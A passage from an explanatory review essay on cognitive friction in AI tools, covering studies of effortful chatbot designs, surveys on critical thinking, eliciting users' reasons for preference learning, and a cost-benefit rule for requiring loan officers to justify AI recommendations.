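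That explanation also suggests a limit to the memory tests. People remember words they have written better than words they have pasted, so a high score may reflect little more than having written the paragraph. It doesn't show that the user understood nuclear power any better, and nobody graded the paragraphs.

### Two ways of demanding writing

Think Multiplier raised frustration more than any other design, and User Echo raised it least. The difference is probably due largely to what people got back. To get a whole paragraph of 50 to 80 words from Think Multiplier, a user had to write a prompt of 100 to 160 words. One participant called this "not a good trade-off", and another felt they were writing for the sake of writing.

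Chen and Gero didn't test the 20-word minimum separately from the cap on replies, which made short prompts nearly useless even when they met the minimum. The minimum alone may therefore be much less annoying than these results suggest.

User Echo asked users for a draft, then gave them feedback and a full answer. People found it only slightly more frustrating than an ordinary chatbot, which is encouraging for a bank that wants officers to write their own view first.

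Chen and Gero suggest that User Echo did little to improve recall because, once people had contributed an idea, they could adopt the chatbot's finished prose without reading it closely. Think Multiplier had people write more than the chatbot throughout, but Chen and Gero acknowledge that the two designs also differ in several other ways. The bank doesn't particularly need the officer to remember her own wording. It would want to know whether her first view helps her notice when the recommendation is wrong, which this experiment couldn't test because it included no wrong recommendations.

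The results for User Echo also show how hard it is to measure ownership with one question. Its ownership ratings rose by about one point, among the smallest increases. But when the interviewer asked participants which of the six chatbots had given them the greatest sense of ownership, they named User Echo second most often. One participant liked being asked for an idea before the chatbot wrote anything.

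People meant different things by ownership. When asked what it depended on, 17 said how much of the work they had done, 14 said whether the ideas were theirs, and 12 said whether they had chosen the wording and structure, with some able to count in more than one group because several answers were allowed. Someone who supplies the idea and accepts the chatbot's wording, such as an officer who writes "sales have recovered" and lets the AI turn it into a memo, owns the text if ownership depends on the ideas but not if it depends on choosing the wording and structure.

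### Slower than having no AI

People took an average of about four and a half minutes to write a paragraph without AI, and between five and six and a half minutes with each of the six awkward chatbots. The ordinary chatbot was 1.3 minutes faster than working alone, and even the quickest of the six took 2 minutes longer than the ordinary one. Working alone was also less frustrating, and people felt more ownership of the paragraphs they wrote that way and remembered them better.

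This comparison somewhat understates how useful chatbots can be, because participants were told to use them even for a short paragraph that required no research and that most people could write unaided. On a longer task, or one that needed facts they didn't have, the AI's help could far outweigh the extra effort. Still, the result is a reason for caution about adding effort to a quick task, because the AI may not save enough time to make up for it.

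Writing without AI was about as mentally demanding as using Timer Lockout, but it raised frustration by only 1.7 points, compared with 7.5 for Timer Lockout. Although people generally find mental effort unpleasant, much of the frustration here seems to have come from the lockout rather than the thinking. One participant said that when the text disappeared, they became preoccupied with "how to deal with this sudden loss of info" instead of developing their ideas.

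Dividing each design's rise in frustration by its rise in mental demand gives a rough measure of how much frustration came with the mental effort. The ratio is 0.3 for working alone, 0.7 for User Echo, 0.8 for Elenchus, about 1 for Think Multiplier and Less is More, 1.1 for Timer Lockout and 1.3 for Hold Reveal. With 24 people, small differences between these ratios aren't meaningful, but the ratio is highest for the two designs that hid a finished answer and lowest for two that made people work on their own ideas.

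### How people got round the rules

Chen and Gero had tried to stop users from padding their prompts, but one participant got past the check by adding long strings of single letters to ordinary requests. Another met the minimum length by pasting the chatbot's earlier replies into new prompts, and also got a longer reply. An officer who copies the AI's own reason into a justification box does much the same thing. A filter could catch the strings of letters fairly easily, but copied text is harder to filter because it is relevant and well written. Blocking it would also block people who quote a reply to question it.

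Participants used both workarounds to get an ordinary chatbot back. Others changed how they worked without avoiding the effort. Users sent an average of six messages to Less is More, compared with about two to the ordinary chatbot. One Less is More user asked for a thesis statement, then a claim, an explanation, some evidence and examples, so the user planned the paragraph while the AI wrote the sentences.

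When a design hid the answer, people often asked for less text, such as a few bullet points they could take in before the answer vanished. One participant said of Timer Lockout, "I just wrote it myself." That might please a teacher who wants students to write without AI, but not a company that wants its staff to check AI advice, because someone who has stopped consulting the AI has no advice to check.

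### When the effort seems worthwhile

Participants disagreed about the same designs, often because they were at different stages of the work. One found Elenchus's questions "pretty helpful" because they suggested directions to think in. Another had already settled on an argument and wanted facts to support it, so more questions only got in the way. One participant praised even Think Multiplier, saying it forced them to think and led to better answers made up mostly of their own points.

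When the interviewer asked people to design their own chatbot, many wanted one that could switch between asking questions and helping directly. Chen and Gero conclude that friction may work better as a set of options than as a fixed rule. They cite ChatGPT's Study Mode, which OpenAI introduced in 2025 to take students through problems step by step, as a sign that some users want such an option. But the people who would most like to skip the thinking can leave it switched off.

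Some workers create the effort for themselves. The information systems researcher Monideepa Tarafdar and colleagues studied 45 knowledge workers at an American public university and found that those who deliberately used AI to challenge their ideas could significantly improve their performance (Dunham, 2026, *Want AI to make your workforce smarter?*). Tarafdar gives the example of a professor who describes a planned course to the AI, explains why it should succeed, and asks for five reasons it might fail.

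The researchers call this "generating friction", though cognitive friction usually means effort that the interface imposes. Here users decide when they want an argument and can stop when they have had enough, which probably makes the effort easier to bear. But people who look for objections to their own ideas may also be more careful workers in general, so a bank can't assume that its other staff would benefit as much if it made them do the same.

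### Designers who had had enough

In *Drag or Traction*, Kocaballi, Kizana and colleagues (2026) watched six designers use an AI tool to think of products for students in four seven-minute tasks. In the first task, the tool displayed its ideas normally. In the next three, it hid every second word, then showed the words slowly one by one, and finally described its ideas only in cryptic metaphors.

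Some of the designers made good use of these obstacles, picking out keywords from the broken text or sketching their own ideas while they waited for the slow text. One treated the metaphors as a game, and another had more ideas with them than under any other condition. But two of the six designers rejected the obstacles. One found them "just annoying" and wanted ideas in order to move on. The other coped for a while but gave up on the metaphors, saying, "This hurts my brain to try to interpret."

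Kocaballi and colleagues call this last reaction "friction fatigue" and suggest that systems should reduce friction as a session goes on. This is plausible, but every participant got the metaphors last, so the designer may have been tired by then or may just have disliked metaphors.

They also argue that the people who most need friction are the least likely to accept it. The designer who found everything annoying had copied the AI's ideas word for word when there was no friction. This is only one person, though, and the 2021 ratings of cognitive forcing suggest something different, since the people who gained less from those designs didn't mind them. There is better evidence that attitudes matter. Kocaballi and colleagues interviewed all six participants beforehand and judged two to have little tolerance for ambiguity, and they were the only two who later rejected the friction.

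### What workers and students say about thinking

Surveys cover far more people than these studies, and although they don't test friction, they show the habits it would have to change. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) collected 936 examples of AI use from 319 people who used AI at work at least once a week. Participants reported thinking critically in 59% of the examples.

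Participants also rated how AI had changed the effort of six kinds of thinking. They reported less effort with AI in 55% to 79% of ratings, depending on the kind. The reduction was smallest for evaluating ideas and checking quality, where they reported more effort in 16% of ratings, compared with 4% or 5% for the other kinds. Designs that make people justify accepting AI advice therefore add effort at the stage where people feel AI reduces it least.

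People who trusted the AI with a task were less likely to report thinking critically about it. Each extra point of confidence in the AI, on a five-point scale, was associated with about half the odds of reporting critical thinking. People with more confidence in their own ability reported more critical thinking. When explaining why they hadn't thought critically, 83 people mentioned trusting or relying on the AI, 55 said the task was trivial, and 44 said they had no time. A salesperson with a daily quota said they could lose their job for missing it and had little time to ponder the results. Asking for a written explanation might prompt people who relied on the AI to think again, but it would only delay the salesperson.

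When people explained why they thought critically, 116 mentioned avoiding bad outcomes and 74 mentioned improving the quality of their work, but only 13 mentioned developing their skills. A bank officer is probably more willing to write down her reasons if doing so helps her avoid an embarrassing mistake than if the bank tells her it will maintain her skills.

For *Thinking Less, Trusting More*, Choudhuri, Sanchez and colleagues (2026) surveyed 299 science and engineering students at five North American universities. Students whose AI use in coursework was one standard deviation higher reported 0.66 standard deviations less reflection, 0.41 less critical thinking and 0.21 less need to understand why things work. Experience with AI didn't seem to protect students from this pattern.

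Choudhuri and colleagues worry about a cycle in which students who rely on AI lose the habit of thinking and so rely on it more. But they questioned each student only once, and students who were never keen on reflection may have taken to AI more readily. The researchers acknowledge that their results are associations and can't show whether the reliance or the lack of reflection came first. If the cycle is real, heavy users would especially dislike having to explain themselves, but would also gain the most from doing so.

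### What people say they want from AI

All this evidence depends on people knowing how they feel about effort and being willing to say so. Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026), in *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, tested this with 50 people who regularly handle email at work. Participants saw pairs of imagined emails, chose which one they would rather have AI help them answer, and wrote down why. The 16 emails varied in how urgent and routine they were, who had sent them and how much effort the reply would take.

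Across 750 choices, people preferred help with emails that would take more effort to answer (a rank correlation of 0.60), and urgency made no difference on average. But when they later ranked four factors by importance, they put urgency first. In their closing comments, 66% mentioned urgency and 32% mentioned effort.

Lai and colleagues call this a complete inversion, which is too strong. The average ranks were 2.06 for urgency and 2.18 for effort, so people rated the two as almost equally important. Even so, these rankings differ greatly from their choices. Lai and colleagues also predicted the choices, with 57.7% accuracy from people's rankings and 61.3% from the patterns in the choices themselves. That gap is small, and the second method had an advantage because its weights came from the choices it was predicting.

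The researchers suggest that "I was in a hurry" sounds more professional than "I didn't want to think about it", and that urgent emails are easier to remember. Even when people wrote their reasons at the moment of choosing, they mentioned urgency more often than the difficulty of the reply (20% against 15%). This is consistent with the study in which shoppers failed to identify what had influenced their choice of stockings. However, these emails were imaginary, and real deadlines might affect people's choices more.

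When a user testing a friction design complains that "it wasted my time," they may have lost time, or they may have disliked the thinking and given the more respectable reason. People can also misjudge how much time AI normally saves them. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) compared predictions with actual results on simple tasks done with and without AI, and found that people overestimate the benefits of using it. Someone who expects AI to save a lot of time will resent a delay more than the real saving would justify.

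### Whether dislike counts against a design

There are good reasons to discount users' dislike of a feature, because a company that removes everything its users complain about may well remove the features that make them think. Timer Lockout was the second most frustrating of Chen and Gero's chatbots and the second best for recall, while the least frustrating one had no clear effect on recall. In the carbohydrate experiment, people caught the AI's mistakes best under the conditions they liked least.

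The opposing view is that a design can't help people who have stopped using it. Kocaballi and colleagues, citing earlier research, expect people to abandon a tool that doesn't let them switch friction off, so they recommend giving users that option. Participants in their study and in Chen and Gero's had agreed to stay for the whole session, so neither study shows how many would otherwise have left. The studies also don't show whether the annoyance fades or builds up after a few weeks. Employees who can't stop using a tool can still avoid the effort, as the doctors who typed nonsense into their alerts did.

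Users' dislike of a design is therefore a reason to expect trouble keeping them, but weak evidence that the design fails to make them think. The details of a complaint are more useful than the overall rating. For example, Elenchus was meant to make users do all the reflecting, so a complaint about that doesn't point to a fault. But if users say that the text disappeared before they had finished reading, the designer could fix that without reducing how much they have to think.

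## Reasons written so that the AI understands the user

A loan officer who overrules an AI system's recommendation to deny a bakery a loan may have a reason that the system could use next time. If she only clicks Reject, the system can't determine whether she is discounting the bakery's one bad year, wants to keep shops open on the high street, or personally likes the bakery, but one sentence from her could make the reason clear.

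### How little a choice says

Developers learn what people want largely by having them compare two chatbot answers and click the better one. Developers then train a second model, called a reward model, to predict these choices, and train the chatbot to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

Each pick conveys very little. A bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) proves that choosing among N fixed options conveys at most log₂ N bits, which is one bit for two options. A predictable choice conveys less. The officer who accepted 86 of 100 recommendations with one click each conveyed an average of about 0.58 bits per file (−(0.86 log₂ 0.86 + 0.14 log₂ 0.14)).

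A single bit can still matter a great deal, since it may separate an excellent option from a terrible one, but it is hard to know what it implies about the next case. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) gives the example of a student who chooses Brown University over Penn State. Most people would guess that the student wanted small classes, not a university that comes early in the alphabet. A standard preference model lacks this common sense and treats every difference between the options as an equally plausible cause of the choice.

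Suppose eight motives would explain the officer's rejection equally well. If she named the right one, the AI would gain three bits of information (log₂ 8 = 3) and could then apply that motive to the case of a florist who lost four months' sales to roadworks. But if she copies a reason from the AI's own recommendation, the AI learns almost nothing about her.

Clicks also don't always show whether people were paying attention. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) points out that when people split almost evenly between two answers, the answers may be equally good or people may not have read them properly. Collecting more clicks of the same kind can't distinguish these two cases.

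### A flurk in the glooben

*Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how easily a choice between two replies can mislead. A user tells a chatbot, "I have a flurk in my glooben!" In one reply, the chatbot apologises for not speaking that language and asks the user to rephrase in English. In the other, it says it is there to help, names the two words it doesn't understand, and asks for more context. An annotator, someone who judges answers for a training dataset, preferred the second reply.

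The annotator's written reasons were about tone. The first reply seemed a little snarky, and asking for English seemed dismissive, while the second was more open to a playful message. The right lesson was to avoid belittling the user, and even a very short answer can follow it. Without these reasons, a system could easily conclude that the annotator liked the second reply for being longer and more precise, and it would learn to write more detailed answers.

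Bell and colleagues used such reasons to write a "constitution", a list of principles for training an AI. A language model turned each reason into general principles. The researchers grouped similar principles, had the model summarise each group, and kept the five summaries that best predicted annotators' choices. They added five principles based on a separate survey of what people wanted from AI in general. For comparison, they made another constitution with an older method, in which a language model infers the principles from the choices alone.

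Of 51 people who saw both lists, 41 personally preferred the one that used reasons, and 40 preferred it for governing AI in the United States. Another 50 people rated the principles one at a time, without knowing which list they came from. Their ratings were similar for both lists and, if anything, slightly higher for the principles guessed from choices.

The 80% preference probably came more from the survey principles than from the reasons. Across the two questions, 70 answers mentioned safety, ethics or fairness, and all 70 favoured the new list. Yet fairness came up in only 0.7% of the annotators' reasons, compared with 11.5% of the survey responses, and safety in 2.5% compared with 10.7%. To show what the reasons contributed, the researchers would have needed a list based on reasons without the survey principles. The flurk example is a good argument that reasons can correct a wrong guess,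 but the experiment doesn't measure how often they do.

Two other studies come closer to testing whether written feedback adds information. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) compared revisions of chatbot answers made with and without the user's written feedback. The revisions made without it fixed the original problem less often, but an AI judge usually preferred them anyway. The judge may have been responding to other qualities, but a developer who relied on it would have thrown away the information users provided.

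*LILO* (2025) tested written feedback in a system that searches for the option a person likes best, on ten problems that included designing a car cab. One message per round worked at least as well as numerical ratings or comparisons between options. In a message, a person can explain which qualities matter and how much, while a comparison covers only two options. The simpler feedback caught up over more rounds, so written reasons seem most useful when the AI has seen few of a person's choices.

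### Letting the AI ask the questions

Users often don't know which of their preferences the AI needs to hear about. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, had GPT-4 interview users to find out. The 388 participants had five minutes to convey which articles they liked to read, when they thought it was acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, or what a valid email address looks like. Some wrote a paragraph, while others answered GPT-4's open questions, answered its yes-or-no questions, or judged examples it had invented. GPT-4 then used their responses to predict their answers to new cases.

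The interviews led to better predictions than the paragraphs in six of ten comparisons, and in seven when the measure also rewarded learning quickly. Yes-or-no questions did better than paragraphs on all three topics, although not all of these differences were statistically significant. Participants could add detail, but a simple yes or no can evidently be useful if the AI chooses the question well.

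Li, Tamkin and colleagues described the goal as minimising a weighted sum of the user's effort and the AI's errors. They measured effort with the mental-demand question from the NASA-TLX workload questionnaire, on a scale from 1 to 7. Participants generally found the interviews no more demanding than writing a paragraph, and yes-or-no questions and examples less demanding. That question didn't measure frustration, so the interviews may still have been more frustrating.

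People who wrote paragraphs also overestimated how much they had covered. On article preferences, they rated their coverage at 5.3 out of 7 before seeing the test cases and 3.9 afterwards. One person wrote that an email address should end in ".com or co.uk" and then accepted one ending in ".edu". Similarly, in *Reflection Before Action* (2025), 40 people wrote about major life decisions without help and thought their reflections were broader and deeper than the researchers' measures indicated.

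### A dialogue about respect

Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, designed an interview meant to help people work out their values as well as state them. In the first of two studies, 21 participants taught an AI what they meant by "respectful" behaviour. They watched a blue character collect apples and rubbish on a small grid divided into four orchards, each belonging to a different character. The dialogue went as follows:

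1. The system showed a varied set of examples, and the participant explained why the blue character's behaviour was or wasn't respectful in each.
2. A language model guessed which features the participant was using and suggested others to consider.
3. The participant said whether each feature mattered and why. Anyone whose definition had changed could go back and revise their answers once.
4. The system found the new example it was least sure about and asked for a judgement and an explanation.

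To find that example, the system compared the probabilities it assigned to "respectful" and "disrespectful". Its uncertainty was 1 minus the difference between them, so probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45 gave an uncertainty of 0.9, while 0.95 and 0.05 gave 0.1.

The language model, GPT-3.5, was not trained further. It reread the whole conversation each time it judged a new scene, and so acted as that person's reward model. In the second study, nine people used the same method to explain what a driverless car should do when every option would hurt someone.

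Blair and colleagues compared this with a version that used examples and explanations but no reflective dialogue, and with small neural networks trained only on people's labels. The last row of the table is an estimate based on how long participants took to label 50 scenes.

| | Respect, 21 people | Car dilemmas, 9 people |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with reflective dialogue | 68% | 65% |
| Accuracy with explanations but no reflection | 59% | 53% |
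| Network trained on the person's own 30 labels | 59% | 79% |
| Network trained on everyone's labels | 48% | 77% |
| Average length of dialogue | 16 minutes | 18 minutes |
| Estimated time to label 30 scenes | 8 minutes | 7 minutes |

The dialogue improved accuracy by 9 points in the first study (p = 0.002) and 12 in the second (p = 0.05). Since both versions included explanations, this is evidence that the AI's questions and suggestions helped, but not that written reasons help on their own.

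Compared with labels, the dialogue did better on respect and much worse on the car dilemmas. People disagreed more about respect, so pooling their labels produced a network that did no better than guessing. The dialogue also needed far fewer examples, four to six per person. But employers pay for people's time, and in the second study about seven minutes of clicking produced a more accurate model than 18 minutes of conversation. GPT-3.5 is now very old, and a current model would probably make better use of what people wrote.

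Blair and colleagues didn't ask participants to rate their workload, so these times are the best evidence on effort. In interviews, most people in the car study could explain their reasoning clearly, but one had decided several difficult cases by "first instinct" or "vibes".

The dialogue changed some people's minds. Seven of the 21 people in the first study went back to revise their answers, as did one of the nine in the second. Many began with a simple idea of respect, such as staying in one's own orchard, and broadened it when an example didn't fit or the system suggested another feature. Others kept their original view.

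### People who can't say what they want

In *The Articulation Barrier*, the software usability specialist Jakob Nielsen (2023) argued that chatbots favour people who write well, and doubted that most people can tell an AI what they want in writing. He cited international tests from between 2012 and 2017 in which about half of adults in many rich countries had trouble drawing meaning from longer texts. Because writing is usually harder than reading, he guessed that fewer than 20% of people in such countries, most likely 10%, could make advanced use of chatbots.

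Nielsen made clear that those percentages are guesses, and he had no large international data on writing. An AI can also make sense of a badly spelled note. But his broader point doesn't depend on literacy. Company departments have been writing specifications for new software for decades and often get software they can't use. Some things people want, such as the shape of a chair, are hard to put into words. If a bank's AI adapted to whatever its officers wrote, it might best serve those who write fluently, whether or not they were the best judges of a loan.

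Other people can write well but have no reason to report. *Why This and Not That?* (Tarvirdians, Hung and Oertel, 2026) studied 62 people who were discussing a major decision, such as changing jobs, with a chatbot. The chatbot tracked how much they said about their feelings, their practical circumstances and their past experience. Normally, it would have steered them towards whichever they had neglected, but in this study it stopped, described the pattern, and asked why they thought it had arisen and what they wanted to discuss next.

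The researchers sorted the 232 answers into nine kinds. The most common (28%) was that the person had deliberately focused on what mattered most. In 16 cases (7%), people couldn't explain the pattern and wrote things like "not sure". This probably underestimates how often people lacked a true reason, because people tend to give a plausible reason when asked for one, as Nisbett and Wilson found in their stockings study. The categories are also hard to apply. When the researchers had AI models re-sort the answers, the model that agreed best with the human coder put only 4 of 11 "no reason" answers in the same category.

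The same study also supports asking people for their reasons. In one set of 19 moments that looked similar to the chatbot, people gave eight different kinds of reason. In 55% of all moments, they chose a different next step than the chatbot would have. But a menu was enough to reveal that choice. Tarvirdians and colleagues also didn't test whether a chatbot that knew the reasons would hold better conversations.

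### Editing instead of writing

If users find it hard to write out their reasons, the AI could write the first draft. In *Intent by Discovery*, Nielsen argues that people find editing far easier than writing from scratch. He calls for a visible record of what an AI believes about its user, which the user could correct or tell the AI to forget. He also thinks designers shouldn't assume that people know what they want, and should help them recognise it by giving them alternatives to react to.

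Wojtowicz and colleagues tested a version of this with 450 people choosing between actions in moral dilemmas and 449 choosing between films. Before the experiment, a language model had listed possible reasons for such choices and condensed them into ten dimensions, such as privacy for the dilemmas and emotional depth for the films. Each person made 20 choices. After each choice, some people saw three short statements about what the choice seemed to reveal, and could keep or remove each one. Others could change each statement's rating on a five-point scale, which for films ran from "skip" to "love". At the end, people compared two written profiles of their preferences, one that used their edits and one based only on their choices.

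| | Keep or remove | Change the rating |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in accuracy from edits, dilemmas | 4.5 points | 2.3 points |
| Gain in accuracy from edits, films | −0.7 points (could be chance) | 2.6 points |
| Preference for edited profile, dilemmas | 0.47 | 0.64 |
| Preference for edited profile, films | 1.07 | 1.37 |

Positive numbers in the last two rows mean that people preferred the profile with their edits, on a six-point scale centred on zero.

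These gains add to a larger one that required nothing from users. In a third group, who saw no statements, limiting the model to the ten dimensions rather than ten arbitrary ones improved its predictions by 8.1 points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films. The edits helped most when the model had seen only a few choices, much as written messages did in *LILO*.

The results for films suggest that users may not reliably judge how well an AI understands them. People who could keep or remove statements clearly preferred the edited profile, but it predicted their choices no better. They may have liked it because it repeated what they had just told the AI. The comparison isn't exact, because people judged profiles made with the original settings and the researchers then tuned the model again before calculating accuracy.

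This experiment can't show that editing is easier or more accurate than writing, because nobody in it wrote their reasons freely or rated their effort. Editing also carries the risk that agreeing with the AI may take less effort than disagreeing. It did in the version with ratings, where the AI had already selected one, just as approving takes less effort when a bank requires reasons only for rejections.

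### Finding a preference or creating one

Sometimes the user may not have a definite preference for the AI to discover. Many psychologists think that people facing an unfamiliar question often construct a preference while answering it. Someone who has never considered whether collecting rubbish is respectful has to decide on the spot, and the AI's suggestions could influence the decision.

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) shows that some stated reasons depend little on the original choice. Fifty people chose between pairs of chatbot answers and explained each choice on a separate page. Four times per person, that page showed the rejected answer as if it were the one they had chosen. Participants did not report 91% of these swaps. One person chose an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. After the swap, they praised the other answer, which wrongly describes Lucifer as a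 planet, as "specific and accurate".

Some explanations matched the answer the person had originally chosen rather than the swapped one, so a trace of the real preference had survived, and others were too vague to match either. These were also brief texts that people had little reason to care about. A loan officer would probably notice if the screen showed that she had approved a loan she had refused, but she might not notice a subtly wrong summary of her priorities.

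To check whether their interviews had changed people's preferences, Li, Tamkin and colleagues compared the answers of people interviewed by GPT-4 with those of people who had written a paragraph. They found no overall shift. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because the average could stay the same if interviews pushed some people towards "yes" and others towards "no". Writing a paragraph also made people think about their preferences, so both groups' preferences could have changed.

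The accuracy of Blair and colleagues' system can't show whether it found a preference or created one either, because participants labelled the test scenes after the dialogue. If a suggestion had given someone a new idea of respect, the system would have had a record of that idea and would still have predicted the later labels well.

To tell the difference, researchers could first have everyone judge a set of scenes. They would then randomly vary what the AI suggests in the dialogue. It would suggest to one group that collecting rubbish might show respect, and to another that leaving apples for the neighbours might. A third group would judge more scenes without a dialogue, to show how much people change through practice alone. Everyone would then judge new scenes.

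If the dialogue mostly uncovers preferences, a model based on it should predict people's judgements from before the dialogue about as well as their later ones. If the dialogue creates preferences, the model should predict the later judgements much better, and the first two groups' views should diverge. Their views could also diverge because the suggestions reminded people of things they already cared about. To distinguish these cases, the researchers could give each group the other's suggestion and test everyone again a month later. If people had only needed reminding, the groups should end up with similar views, whereas created preferences might still depend on which suggestion came first.

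People often form sensible views by talking things through, so a preference created by the AI's questions isn't necessarily bad. But the bank would want to know where its officers' priorities came from. If the AI keeps asking about the high street, an officer may start to favour local shops and explain this to the AI. The AI would then recommend more loans to those shops, and the bank's lending policy would have changed because of a question that nobody there chose to ask.

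## When the effort pays for itself

A bank that makes its officers write reasons spends their time to avoid bad decisions. Whether this is worthwhile depends heavily on how often the AI is wrong, and the experiments set that rate artificially. A simple rule makes it possible to try other rates. Requiring a reason for every recommendation pays when

f × d × L − (1 − f) × r × G > c

- f is the share of the AI's recommendations that are flawed.
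- d is the drop in how often people accept flawed recommendations once they have to write reasons. A drop from 65% to 41% makes d 0.24.
- L is the loss from accepting a flawed recommendation.
- r is the rise in how often people reject sound recommendations.
- G is the value of a sound recommendation, which they lose by rejecting it.
- c is the cost of writing one reason, mainly in time.

L, G and c have to be in the same unit, such as dollars. The first product is the average saving per recommendation from avoided mistakes, and the second is the average loss from rejecting good advice.

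The loss from rejecting right advice can cancel out the gain from rejecting wrong advice. In the carbohydrate experiment, where a quarter of the advice was wrong, the forcing designs cut acceptance of wrong advice by 16 percentage points and of right advice by roughly 5. Per piece of advice, they prevented about 0.25 × 0.16 = 0.040 mistakes and added about 0.75 × 0.05 = 0.038. If both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, the designs had almost no net benefit, even before counting users' time.

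### Twenty-two seconds a reason

Tao and colleagues provide enough figures for a worked example. Among students who did not accept every suggestion, those who wrote reasons took a median of 296.6 seconds over eight suggestions, and those who only clicked took 120.5. The difference is about 22 seconds per suggestion. Students who wrote reasons rejected no more of the sound suggestions, so r can be set to zero for now. Avoiding one bad acceptance then takes 22 seconds divided by f × d.

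| Flawed suggestions | Reasons written per error avoided | Time per error avoided | Time if d were half as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 8 | 3 minutes | 6 minutes |
| 1 in 5 | 21 | 8 minutes | 15 minutes |
| 1 in 10 | 42 | 15 minutes | 31 minutes |
| 1 in 20 | 83 | 31 minutes | 61 minutes |
| 1 in 100 | 417 | 2.5 hours | 5 hours |

The last column is there because d may itself fall when errors are rare.

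These figures are only illustrative, because having to write may have changed which students were selective. They also combine times from the selective students alone with a 24-point drop among all students. The drop among the selective students was about 19 points, which would raise the 3 minutes to almost 4 and the 31 minutes to 39.

The assumption that r is zero matters even more. The experiment's confidence interval includes a rise of about 4 points in the rejection of sound suggestions. If one suggestion in twenty is flawed, a rise that small would mean students rejected about three more sound suggestions for every additional flawed one they avoided. With d at 0.24, r at 0.04 and both mistakes equally harmful, requiring reasons does more harm than good unless more than one suggestion in seven is flawed.

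### Which decisions to ask about

High stakes alone don't justify asking for reasons. Suppose a wrong loan decision costs the bank $2,000 in either direction, and the officer's time costs $60 an hour, so that each reason costs about 37 cents. If one recommendation in twenty is flawed, and requiring reasons doesn't make officers reject any more good recommendations (r = 0), the requirement saves $24 per file, far more than the 37 cents. But if it makes them reject an additional 4% of good recommendations (r = 0.04), the bank also loses $76 per file. Larger loans don't help, because they increase the savings and the losses in proportion.

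High stakes therefore justify the time the officer spends explaining, but only if explaining doesn't lead to worse decisions. The case for asking for an explanation is strongest when accepting bad advice does much more harm than rejecting good advice. For example, paying a fraudster may lose the whole sum, while holding up a genuine payment delays it by an hour.

High stakes don't guarantee that friction will work, either. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper about manipulative chatbots, cites an experiment in which 373 people judged whether psychiatric patients would become violent. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias from the AI's recommendations, particularly among people with a low need for cognition.

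Asking for reasons only when the AI is likely to be wrong is more promising because it improves both sides of the rule. Suppose 5 of 100 recommendations are flawed, and the AI marks 20 as uncertain, including 4 of the flawed ones. Asking for reasons on all 100 files would avoid 1.2 errors and take 37 minutes, while asking on only the 20 would avoid almost 1 error and take 7 minutes. If r is 0.04, the officer would also wrongly reject fewer than one sound recommendation instead of nearly four.

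This works only if the AI tends to be less sure when it is wrong. An AI that overlooked the burst pipe might still be quite sure that the baker is a bad risk.

For learners, the rule also needs a term for the value of better decisions later. A trainee may catch fewer errors than an experienced officer because she knows less about lending, so d could be smaller for her. Writing an explanation could still be worthwhile if it taught her to judge files without AI help, though the experiments on unassisted performance give more support to asking her what she would check next.

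### The user's own calculation

Users seem to weigh costs and benefits too. Vasconcelos and colleagues had people decide which of four exits a maze led to, with advice from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. In some versions, the AI highlighted its path. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could see the mistake.

In small mazes, the highlighted path made no difference to overreliance, probably because people could easily find the exit themselves. It reduced overreliance in the largest mazes, which were 50 squares on each side. Written directions such as "left, up, right" did not help, presumably because following them was almost as much work as solving the maze. In one version, the path turned blue after crossing a wall, and nobody accepted a wrong answer, though only 15 people saw that version.

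The same people also relied less on wrong advice when a correct answer earned them 50 cents than when it earned one cent. In another experiment, participants could give up part of their pay for an explanation. They would give up about 19 more credits, out of 100, for the highlighted path than for the written directions.

Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that cognitive forcing works by making it take more effort to rely on the AI. A text box adds little effort if the officer can type "looks fine" and move on. She also bears the effort of checking, c, while the bank bears most of the loss from a mistake, L, so she has less reason to check than the bank would like.

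A bank could instead make checking easier without requiring any writing, for instance by linking the AI's income figure to the page it came from, with the repair bill beside it. But the mazes were unusually well suited to this approach because every mistake appeared in the explanation, and a fact that the AI has left out of its recommendation is harder to highlight.

### What an interruption can prove

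In a post on the blog *Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science*, the computer scientist Jessica Hullman says she is disappointed by the results of experiments on cognitive forcing, because all the researchers had to do was interrupt people. If an interruption prevents a mistake, she argues, researchers were wrong to assume that people had been deciding deliberately. She expects the harder problems to be those in which people do think but are guided by their existing beliefs and intuitions.

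She thinks stopping people may well work better than most alternatives, and she would rather researchers said so than credited a clever new explanation. Someone replied to her post that people rarely interrupt themselves, so even a simple interruption may do something they wouldn't have done alone.

In what appears to be her own follow-up comment, Hullman suggests using the effect of an interruption as a baseline for what attention alone can achieve, then testing whether a more elaborate design adds anything. For the bank, d would be the extra drop from written reasons compared with a quicker interruption, and c would be the extra time.

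Suppose a ten-second pause reduced acceptance of flawed advice by 15 percentage points, and writing a reason, which took 22 seconds, reduced it by 24. If one recommendation in twenty were flawed, users would spend about 22 minutes pausing for each error avoided. Writing a reason instead would avoid more errors, but each additional one would take about 44 minutes. These numbers are invented because no experiment has measured both effects on the same task, but they show how writing a reason can seem worthwhile compared with one-click acceptance and not worthwhile compared with a pause.

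Her argument also suggests that d depends on how inattentive people were to begin with. Students doing an ungraded exercise may have had more room to improve than an officer whose name goes on the loan.

Jason Collins, who writes about behavioural science, is more sceptical of the whole field. In the newsletter *Blog posts since my last newsletter (back in May)…*, he writes that its experimental practices "remind me of psychology circa 2005". Many psychology findings from that period later failed to replicate. He also objects to calling people biased for following AI advice when researchers have deceived them about its accuracy. His criticisms are a good reason not to base a bank's policy on an effect size from one classroom.

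### Friction that adapts

Several research groups have tested systems that decide when to intervene or how much help to give. None of these systems asked users to write out their reasons, so the studies tested when to add friction rather than whether writing out reasons helps.

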